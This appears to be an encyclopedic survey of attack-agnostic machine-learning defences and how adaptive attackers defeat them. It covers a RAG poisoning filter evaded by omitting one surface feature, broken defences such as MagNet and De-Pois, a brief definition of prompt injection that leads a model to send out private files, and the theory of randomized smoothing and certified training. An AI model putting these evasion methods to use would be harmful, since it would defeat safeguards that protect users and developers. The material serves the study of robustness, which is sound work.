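# Attack-agnostic defences in AI safety and whether they survive adaptive attackers

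## What an attack-agnostic defence claims and what an adaptive attacker does

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it in a way no viewer would notice, or word a request carefully enough that a language model answers what its developer trained it to refuse. Many designers of defences collect known attacks and train the model to resist them, or train a detector to recognise them. An attack-agnostic defence is designed without examples or knowledge of the specific attack it will face. Such defences include cleaning the training data, rejecting improbable text, adding random noise to inputs, and training a network so that its robustness can be proved.

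Attack-agnostic defences are attractive because nobody can collect attacks that do not exist yet. Their hardest test is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs an attack against it after it is in place. Many defences are instead tested with static attacks, which testers take unchanged from earlier work. A defence that performs very well against static attacks can still be useless against an adaptive one.

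### One filter and two attackers

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both cases on one system. The system used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches documents for each question and a language model answers from them. Anyone who can write to the document collection can plant false passages in it. The published attack PoisonedRAG plants five per question, and Mohanty and colleagues reused its passages for 100 questions against a collection of 2.68 million. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts or targets on which the attacker gets the intended result, was 79% with no defence and 1% with their three-layer defence. Nearly all of the drop came from the first layer, a filter that scores how suspicious each document is. It stopped the planted passages on 99 of the 100 questions.

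They then gave the attacker a description of the filter. The attacker kept the false passages the same but left out one surface feature that the filter relied on, and all 500 documents passed. Attack success was 62% with the full defence and 56% without it, so the defence made things slightly worse on these questions. On a second collection, HotpotQA, attack success was 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

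The filter collapsed because it depended on its least attack-agnostic part, a single check that matched a pattern in the published attack. It combined three measures of suspicion, but every original passage scored exactly 0.500, the threshold for blocking, and the whole score came from that check. The two more general measures, for odd word statistics and for distance from other documents, never brought the altered passages near the threshold. The attacker was also mild, running no optimization and having no access to the search program's internals, so the result gives little indication of how badly the filter would do against a stronger one.

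### Threat models and kinds of attack

A defence can be evaluated only against a specified attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's weights.

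For images, the usual threat is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Given a natural input $x$, a distance measure $D$ and a budget $\epsilon$, an altered input $x'$ is adversarial if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies it. The inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ form a norm ball. The distance measure is usually one of a family of norms: $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, $L_1$ is the sum of all the changes, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack, so a better attack may lower it. Certified accuracy is the share for which there is a proof that the model classifies every input in the ball correctly.

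Attackers also differ in what they can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and its gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input, while one with black-box access sees only outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides the black-box case further, because an attacker who receives the model's numerical scores for each possible output has much more information than one who receives only the finished text.

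Language models brought two further threats, which Nasr and colleagues distinguish by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer by trying to get the model to do what the developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by hiding instructions in data the model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page. These instructions might make the model send out the user's private files.

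Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants training examples that give the finished model a behaviour the attacker wants. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, distinguish attacks that lower a model's accuracy across the board from attacks that cause errors on chosen inputs. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input. (PoisonedRAG poisons the documents that a model consults when it answers, and leaves its training data alone.)

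### Three meanings of "attack-agnostic"

Writers use "attack-agnostic" for three claims of very different strength. They may mean that a defence's designers built it without attack examples, proved that it withstands every attack in a stated set, or tested it on attacks they had not used to design it.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes an early attack-agnostic defence, which it calls "attack-independent". Meng and Chen trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on ordinary images alone, with no examples of attacks. An autoencoder copies familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so MagNet rejects any image with a large copying error and passes the autoencoder's copy of every other image to the classifier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its accuracy was above 99% against nine of ten existing attacks and 92% against the tenth. The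 attackers in these tests knew the classifier but not MagNet. When Meng and Chen attacked the copying stage directly, MagNet's accuracy fell to zero. They conceded that their good results might merely reflect weak attacks, and within months Carlini and Wagner reported in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) that they could bypass MagNet more than 99% of the time.

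The claim of proof appears, in part, in CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, called attack-agnostic. CLEVER is a measuring instrument and defends nothing. It starts from a theorem. Let $f_c(x_0)$ be the network's score for the class it predicts on input $x_0$, let $f_j(x_0)$ be its score for a rival class, and let $L_j$ be the fastest rate at which the gap between them can change per unit of distance. Then the prediction survives every perturbation $\delta$ with

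$$\|\delta\|_p \le \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x_0) - f_j(x_0)}{L_j}.$$

If the top class's score exceeds its nearest rival's by 2, and that gap can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, no change to the input shorter than 0.5 can flip the answer, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. This maximum rate of change, $L_j$, is hard to find for a large network. Weng and colleagues estimated it by applying extreme value theory to gradients at randomly chosen points near the input.

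Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't guarantee it. In his counterexample, a rounding step is placed in front of a fragile network. The combined function is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are all zero and the score is very high, although the network is as fragile as before. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, later adapted the score to networks with such input transformations. This fixes the the problem in the counterexample, but the score is still an estimate, so only the theorem behind it is attack-agnostic in the strong sense.

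De-Pois, by Chen and colleagues, used the term "attack-agnostic" in its title and based its claim of generality on tests. The defence generates more data resembling a small trusted set and trains a "mimic" model on the result. It classifies new examples as poisoned if they score below a boundary under this model. Accuracy averaged more than 0.9 across four published types of poisoning attack, but all four predated De-Pois and none was adapted to evade it.

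In *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022) searched for changes to MNIST images that would fool De-Pois's mimic model and the classifier together. In a black-box version, they first trained copies of both. The defended system's accuracy fell from 100% to between 21% and 40%, depending on the attacker's access and on whether the figures come from the paper's text or its table, which disagree. The researchers acknowledge that the changes are large enough for the images to look obviously poisoned to a person. They also tested only whether the images passed the filter and fooled the classifier, without retraining it on them, so the result is good evidence against the filter but weaker evidence about the damage real poisoning would do.

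### What each family still takes for granted

Attack-agnostic defences do not need attack examples, but each main family still depends on some assumption about the threat.

| Family | What it does | What has to be true of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer | The attacker makes only a small change, under the chosen norm |
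| Certified training | Trains a network so that someone can prove it correct over a whole norm ball | The attacker stays inside that ball |
| Perplexity filters | Reject text with high perplexity, that is, text a language model finds improbable | Attack text is improbable |
| Poison filters | Remove examples or documents that stand out from clean ones | Poison looks different from clean data |
| Knowledge filters | Remove dangerous material from the training data | The attacker cannot supply the missing knowledge |

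The assumption that an attacker makes only a small change suits photographs, where a tiny alteration leaves the subject the same, but it suits malware badly. As Carlini and colleagues note, a malware writer needs only to keep the program working while it evades detection, and may rewrite as much of it as that takes. The choice of norm matters even for images. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, got past MagNet with $L_1$ attacks aimed at the undefended classifier.

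Perplexity filters have become less reliable as language models have improved, because an attacker can use a model to write the attack. Mohanty and colleagues cite figures for the PoisonedRAG passages on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Perplexity scored 0.25 on one collection and 0.12 on another, both worse than guessing, so the planted text tended to look more natural than the genuine text. These passages are also hard for poison filters to catch, because their only defect is that they are false, which no surface statistic measures. De-Pois needs both a visible difference between poison and clean data and a stock of examples that the defender already trusts.

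Knowledge filtering is a form of data curation, which means removing or rewriting training data to prevent an unwanted behaviour or capability. A model that never learned a dangerous subject cannot recall it. But an attacker may be able to supply the missing material in the prompt or, if the weights are public, restore it by further training (adversarial fine-tuning).

### Why the attacker gets to know the defence

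The attacker is given a description of the filter, following a convention from cryptography. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy of the system. Only the key should be secret, and the system should be able to "fall into the hands of the enemy without inconvenience", in the English of Financial Cryptography's *Kerckhoffs' 6 principles from 1883* (2004). Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, arguing that even a black-box threat model should not treat the defence algorithm as a secret. They consider tests against an attacker unaware of the defence an absolute minimum, because such tests don't show how the defence will fare against later attacks.

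A defender may still have something like a secret key. By their account, it must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input qualifies. For MagNet, Meng and Chen similarly trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each use. An attack built on one of the eight always beat that one and usually failed on the other seven, so accuracy was about 81%, close to what one would expect from a one-in-eight chance of a match. But a key with only eight possible values is very short, and an attacker who knows the scheme can look for a single image that beats all eight autoencoders.

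An adaptive attacker must stay within the threat model that the defence is claimed to cover. If a defence is claimed to be robust to $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5, an $L_\infty$ attack outside that range may show that the claim has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore judged each defence they attacked under the threat model its designers had chosen.

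### Why failed attacks prove so little

Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists. Herley (2016) argues similarly in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that, for computer security in general, observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure.

For adversarial examples, let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the size of the smallest change that fools the model on a given input. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on $\Delta_{\min}$, and more attacks can tighten it, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound, which attacks never provide. Random trials do not help much either. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches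 deliberately may go straight to one.

Another reason to distrust a failed attack is that its search may have broken down. Many attacks follow the model's gradients, and a defence can make those gradients useless without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and Goodfellow's staircase is a simple case of it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an experiment can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

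One successful attack from a given set refutes the claim that no attack in that set works. But many defences for language models are claimed only to make attacks succeed less often or require more resources. To refute such a claim, a critic has to show that an attacker allowed by the threat model can succeed often or with few resources.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Only a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, and it covers only those inside the stated set. A proof also applies to a mathematical object, which may differ from the program that runs. Goodfellow points out that rounding on a digital computer turns any non-constant function into a series of jumps, so a theorem about smoothly varying functions may not strictly apply to the software. Proofs can also show that no filter of a certain kind can catch everything.

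Experiments that use larger changes than a proof assumes, or changes of a different kind, measure how much of the practical threat the proof doesn't cover. They can't contradict the theorem, because they fall outside its assumptions.

Independent attacks on published defences give the firmest negative results, since the attackers have no stake in the defence and a working attack proves that it can be broken. They are a poor guide to how many defences fail overall, because researchers choose which defences to attack and seldom publish failed attempts. In controlled tests on language models and their training data, researchers can train two models that differ only in whether the data was filtered, and attribute a difference in behaviour to the filter. That conclusion applies only to the attacks tested, and an adaptive attacker may choose another.

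Large tests, in which many people or AI agents attack the same systems, cover a wider range of ideas than one team would try, and they can show how much time and how many attempts a successful attack takes. When every entrant fails, the organizers learn how much effort the systems withstood under the access they allowed.

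## What randomized smoothing proves

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, can give a classifier of any size or design a proof of robustness. Versions for language models vote over randomly altered prompts. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee for this procedure in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. They adapted differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one person's record can affect a published result, by treating pixels as the records. Noise can limit how much an attacker shifts the output probabilities by making small changes to the pixels.

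Their defence, PixelDP, gave the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but their formula produced much smaller radii than the method could support. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius provable from the same information.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

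Let $f$ be the base classifier, usually a neural network. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise disturbs the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The theorem is that $g$ gives the same answer at $x + \delta$ for every change $\delta$ with $L_2$ length below

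$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and, by symmetry, $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$.

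A change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The noise is far larger than the attack it protects against. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise added to a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, typically has length 28.

### Why the radius holds against every attacker

In the proof, the noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud around it. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to $x$ moves the cloud by $\delta$ without changing its shape.

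All the defender knows about $f$ is how often it gives each answer within the original cloud. To cover every possible network, Cohen and colleagues looked for the $f$ that would suffer most from the shift while matching those frequencies. Class A loses the most votes if $f$ answers A at exactly the points that the moving cloud leaves behind. For Gaussian noise, the density of the new cloud at a point $z$, divided by the density of the old one, is

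$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta^{T}(z-x) - \|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $f$ therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with A on the near side. This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 on the best way to tell two distributions apart.

The rest of the calculation is one-dimensional. Along $\delta$, the cloud is a bell curve, so the boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ beyond $x$. After the shift, A still has at least a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$ of the votes. By the same reasoning, the runner-up has at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. A is guaranteed to stay ahead while the first bound is larger than the second, and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives $R$. In the worked example, an attack of length 0.5 can push A down to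 61% and the runner-up up to 39%, so the answer doesn't change, but at length 0.64 they could tie.

This argument holds however the attacker finds $\delta$. The attacker may know the weights, the value of $\sigma$, the code and the theorem, and may have unlimited computing power, because the proof already assumes the worst network and the worst direction. Gradient masking can make a weak defence look strong in experiments, but it does not affect the proof. However, the attacker must not be able to predict the noise, so the defender has to draw new noise after each input arrives.

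Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without more information. For any change longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ changes its answer. A particular classifier may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues constructed one that gives the same answer everywhere, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius for it.

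The theorem guarantees only that the answer will not change within the certified radius. A wrong answer can also have a large radius, so certified accuracy counts only correct answers. The theorem applies to $f$ as trained, including any backdoor from poisoned training data, and assumes exact arithmetic.

### Sampling, abstention and cost

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues classified 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. They assumed that one runner-up gets all the remaining votes, which reduces the formula to $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and they used the lower bound in place of $p_A$. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

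In the worked example, if 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.897, and sampling reduces the radius only from 0.64 to 0.63. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so 50,000 certificates would include at most 50 false ones on average.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the assumption about the runner-up can shrink the certified radius much more when the noise spreads votes over many classes. With $p_A = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.10$, the full formula gives a radius of $0.58\sigma$, while the simplified one gives none.

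The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, which gives a maximum radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum only to about $4.3\sigma$.

On a single graphics card, certification took 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, and 110 seconds for ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes a second network that predicts the result of the vote, and a statistical correction for that network's errors. Such corrections normally assume that new inputs resemble those used for calibration, which Cohen and colleagues' procedure does not need to assume.

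Predicting without a certificate takes far less computation. With 100 copies per ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image, answered correctly on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. But an attacker can exploit abstention. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly shorter than $R$ may bring the top two classes so close to a tie that the system keeps abstaining. The theorem does not prevent this, because it only protects against a changed answer.

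### The loss of accuracy as noise grows

The radius is proportional to $\sigma$, but the base classifier has to recognise images through the noise. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images still fell from 83% at $\sigma = 0.12$ to 47% at $\sigma = 1.00$.

The best $\sigma$ therefore depends on the attack size the defender cares about. At $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61% at radius 0.25 but zero at radius 1.0, which is above the sampling ceiling of 0.95. At $\sigma = 1.00$, it was 41% at radius 0.25 and 22% at radius 1.0. *CEAR* (2026), which smooths groups of networks, shows the same trade-off.

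*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a geometric reason for part of the loss. If a class occupies a narrow region of the input space, most noisy copies of its members land outside that region. As $\sigma$ grows, the region that the smoothed classifier assigns to the class shrinks and eventually disappears.

One way to avoid the trade-off is to choose $\sigma$ separately for each input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the guarantee still holds if $\sigma$ is constant in the neighbourhood of each input, and trains a second network to set $\sigma$. On CIFAR-10 the method performed well at both small and large radii, but it needed 60% more computation at prediction time.

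### Diffusion denoisers

Since the theorem places no conditions on $f$, a defender can also remove the noise before classifying. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to recover pictures from noisy versions. They found the step in the model's schedule where the noise level matches the chosen $\sigma$, ran the denoiser once, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither model needed retraining. The denoiser and classifier together form a new $f$, so the proof applies unchanged. Denoising without the vote and radius calculation is often called diffusion purification, and it has no such proof.

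On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71%, from 49% for Cohen and colleagues and 57% for the best methods in between. Accuracy on clean images was 83%, against 67% in 2019. The classifier's additional training data could have explained the gain, so Carlini and colleagues also tested a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning on denoised images, it reached 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, about the same as the larger classifier's 63.0% without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the denoiser.

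The advantage disappears at high noise. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, the method certified 13% of images, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model "hallucinates" when an image is very noisy, producing a clear picture of the wrong object. Running the denoiser for many random steps made the pictures sharper but less faithful to the originals. A hallucination cannot invalidate a certificate, because it counts in the vote like any other error, but it reduces the correct class's share of the vote and therefore the certified radius.

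Later work has tried to make the classifier tolerate these errors. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) used the classifier's confidence to spot hallucinated images during fine-tuning, and changed only about 1% of its parameters. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searched for noise that caused the denoiser to make large errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

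### Certified accuracy up to 2026

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used the diffusion model itself as the classifier. They certified more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 and more than 70% at radius 0.5, without additional data. The table gives the percentage of test images certified at each $L_2$ radius. Where the researchers tried several values of $\sigma$, it uses the best one for each radius.

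| Source | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues, 2018 | 22 | 2 | – | 16 | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61 | 43 | 22 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | over 80 | over 70 | – | – | – | – | – |
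| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each of their ImageNet figures has a standard error of four or five points, and their lead at radius 0.5 may be due to chance. Their gain at radius 3.0 is more convincing, although a fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' method reached 22% in the same comparison. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues did, which may explain their lower figures at small radii.

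Two papers report higher numbers on a different basis. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its certificate relies on approximate structure in a pretrained network's internal representations. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86% at $L_1$ radius 0.5 and 81% at 3.0, where the best earlier method in its comparison had 29%. The method saves time by passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs a valid bound on the votes of the real network, which an approximation does not automatically provide.

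Many papers also compare methods by average certified radius, which can mislead. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily high average. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an unlimited radius on every image it gets right, so its average can be high even if it gets most images wrong. Sun and colleagues also reached a record average on CIFAR-10 with training strategies such as discarding hard examples. Certified accuracy at fixed radii is harder to inflate this way, because a very large radius on one image cannot make up for a failure on another.

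### The dimension barrier for $L_\infty$ guarantees

Research on image attacks often uses the $L_\infty$ norm instead, and lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. An $L_2$ certificate covers all such changes only if it reaches the corners of the $L_\infty$ ball, where every value changes by the maximum. With $d$ values, the corners lie $\sqrt{d} \times 8/255$ away, which is about 1.74 for a 32×32 colour image and about 12.2 for a 224×224 one. Cohen and colleagues certified 14% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.5, so they would have certified at most 14% at 1.74. The ImageNet figures in the table stop at radius 3.0, enough to cover an $L_\infty$ change of about 2/255.

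Cohen and colleagues suspected that noise of another shape might suit other norms. Three groups showed in 2020 that this cannot solve the problem for $L_\infty$. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each value from any continuous, symmetric distribution. They considered a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and answers according to the total. An attacker who adds a small amount $t$ to every value moves the total by $td$, while the noise spreads it by only about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A change of order $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ per value is therefore enough to flip the answer. Their exact limit on the $L_\infty$ radius, for $p_A$ of at least one half, is

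$$r_\infty \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

Gaussian noise certifies an $L_\infty$ radius of 2.9/255 for a 32×32 image with the numbers from the worked example, and no other noise of this kind could certify more than 5.1/255.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that an $L_\infty$ guarantee for every base classifier requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to the dimension $d$ for nearly every pixel. The noise must look almost the same after any shift the attacker can make, since otherwise some classifier could tell the difference. Shifts towards the corners of the $L_\infty$ ball are long and point in many independent directions, so the noise must be widely spread in all of them. Because pixel values have a fixed range,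 the noise must obscure the picture in large enough images.

Blum and colleagues' theorem is less restrictive at ordinary image sizes than this suggests. For a radius of 8/255 and a gap of 0.5 between the top two probabilities, the theorem requires an average noise level of only about 0.09 on CIFAR-10, while Gaussian smoothing needs about 2.6. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize the theorem's constants. For independent noise, Kumar and colleagues' limit allows at most about a twofold improvement over Gaussian noise in this case.

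*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) proves the most general limit. When the input dimension $d$ is high, no smoothing scheme that uses only the label probabilities can certify useful accuracy beyond an $L_\infty$ radius of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, even if the noise varies from input to input. For a general $L_p$ norm with $p > 2$, the limit is of order $d^{1/p - 1/2}$. The constants are unstated, so these rates don't give a figure for a particular image size.

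When $p$ is 2 or less, the limit does not shrink with dimension, and the shape of the noise can make a real difference. With uniform noise, Yang and colleagues certified 55% of ImageNet images at $L_1$ radius 0.5, against 48% for the earlier Laplace noise, and 25% against 14% at radius 4.0. The $L_2$ limit cited in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does not shrink with dimension for Gaussian noise either. It contains a factor of $5/\sqrt{d}$, but that factor multiplies the typical length of the noise, about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the dimension cancels and leaves a limit of about $5\sigma$.

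Larger images are not always harder to protect. Cohen and colleagues proved that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the $\sigma$ and twice the $L_2$ radius, if the classifier first averages each 2×2 block of pixels. The square root of $d$ also doubles, so the $L_\infty$ radius stays the same. The $L_\infty$ radius shrinks only when a larger image cannot tolerate proportionally more noise.

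A defender can get past the barrier by using more information than the label probabilities. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses the structure of the data, discarding directions in which natural images hardly vary and adding noise only in the rest. Certified training uses the network's own weights and does much better under $L_\infty$. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reached a certified accuracy of 41.78% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

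## What certified training proves

Randomized smoothing uses only the base classifier's answers. A defender who also uses the network's weights can calculate a bound on how far its output could move if every input value changed slightly. For an ordinary network, this bound is usually too loose to prove anything. Certified training includes the calculation in training, which produces a network whose answers a computer can prove stable over a whole norm ball. This is usually an $L_\infty$ ball, the kind for which smoothing is weakest, and the proof involves no sampling.

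Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of why a proof is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack. They attacked a small digit classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the network's error while keeping it within the allowed distance of the original image. On one image of an eight, PGD found no change that fooled the network in 200 steps with 10 random restarts, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

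### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues trained networks with interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a range for every number inside the network. If each pixel value may move by up to $\epsilon$, the allowed inputs form a box with centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$ of $\epsilon$ in every coordinate. A linear layer turns an input $x$ into $Wx + b$. The smallest box that contains all its possible outputs has

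$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with every entry made positive. The centre passes through the layer like any other input. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction raises the output, so negative weights widen the range as much as positive ones.

Between linear layers, most of these networks apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. It never decreases, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of each range:

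$$[l, u] \;\mapsto\; [\max(0, l),\ \max(0, u)].$$

After the last layer, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. IBP gives the correct class its lowest score and every other class its highest. If the correct class still has the highest score, no input in the box can change the answer, however the attacker searches. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

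### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, both equal to 0.5 and each free to move by 0.1. It computes $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The margin, meaning the correct class's lead over its rival, is $h_1 - h_2$. For the linear layer,

$$\mu' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

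The two sums therefore lie in $[0.8, 1.2]$ and $[-0.2, 0.2]$. After the ReLU, $h_1$ lies in $[0.8, 1.2]$ and $h_2$ in $[0, 0.2]$, so the margin is at least $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

The true minimum is 0.8. For $h_1$ to equal 0.8, both inputs must be 0.4, but for $h_2$ to equal 0.2, $x_1$ must be 0.6, so no single input does both. IBP keeps a separate range for each unit and discards the relationship between units, so it allows a combination that cannot occur. The network meets a specification that requires a margin of 0.7, but IBP can't certify this.

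Interval bound propagation (IBP) never underestimates the range of a network's possible outputs, so it never certifies a fragile network, though it may fail to certify a robust one. Its overestimates can become very large in deep networks, because each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the one before.

### Training on the worst case

Gowal and colleagues put the worst-case scores into the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let $z$ be the network's scores on the original image, $\hat z(\epsilon)$ the worst-case scores from IBP, $y$ the correct class and $\ell$ the usual classification loss. They minimized

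$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon), y).$$

Using the full worst-case term from the start made training unstable, so training began with $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, which is ordinary training. Then $\kappa$ was lowered to one half and $\epsilon$ was raised to its target. Merging the last linear layer with the subtraction that gives the margin also removed one source of looseness in the bounds.

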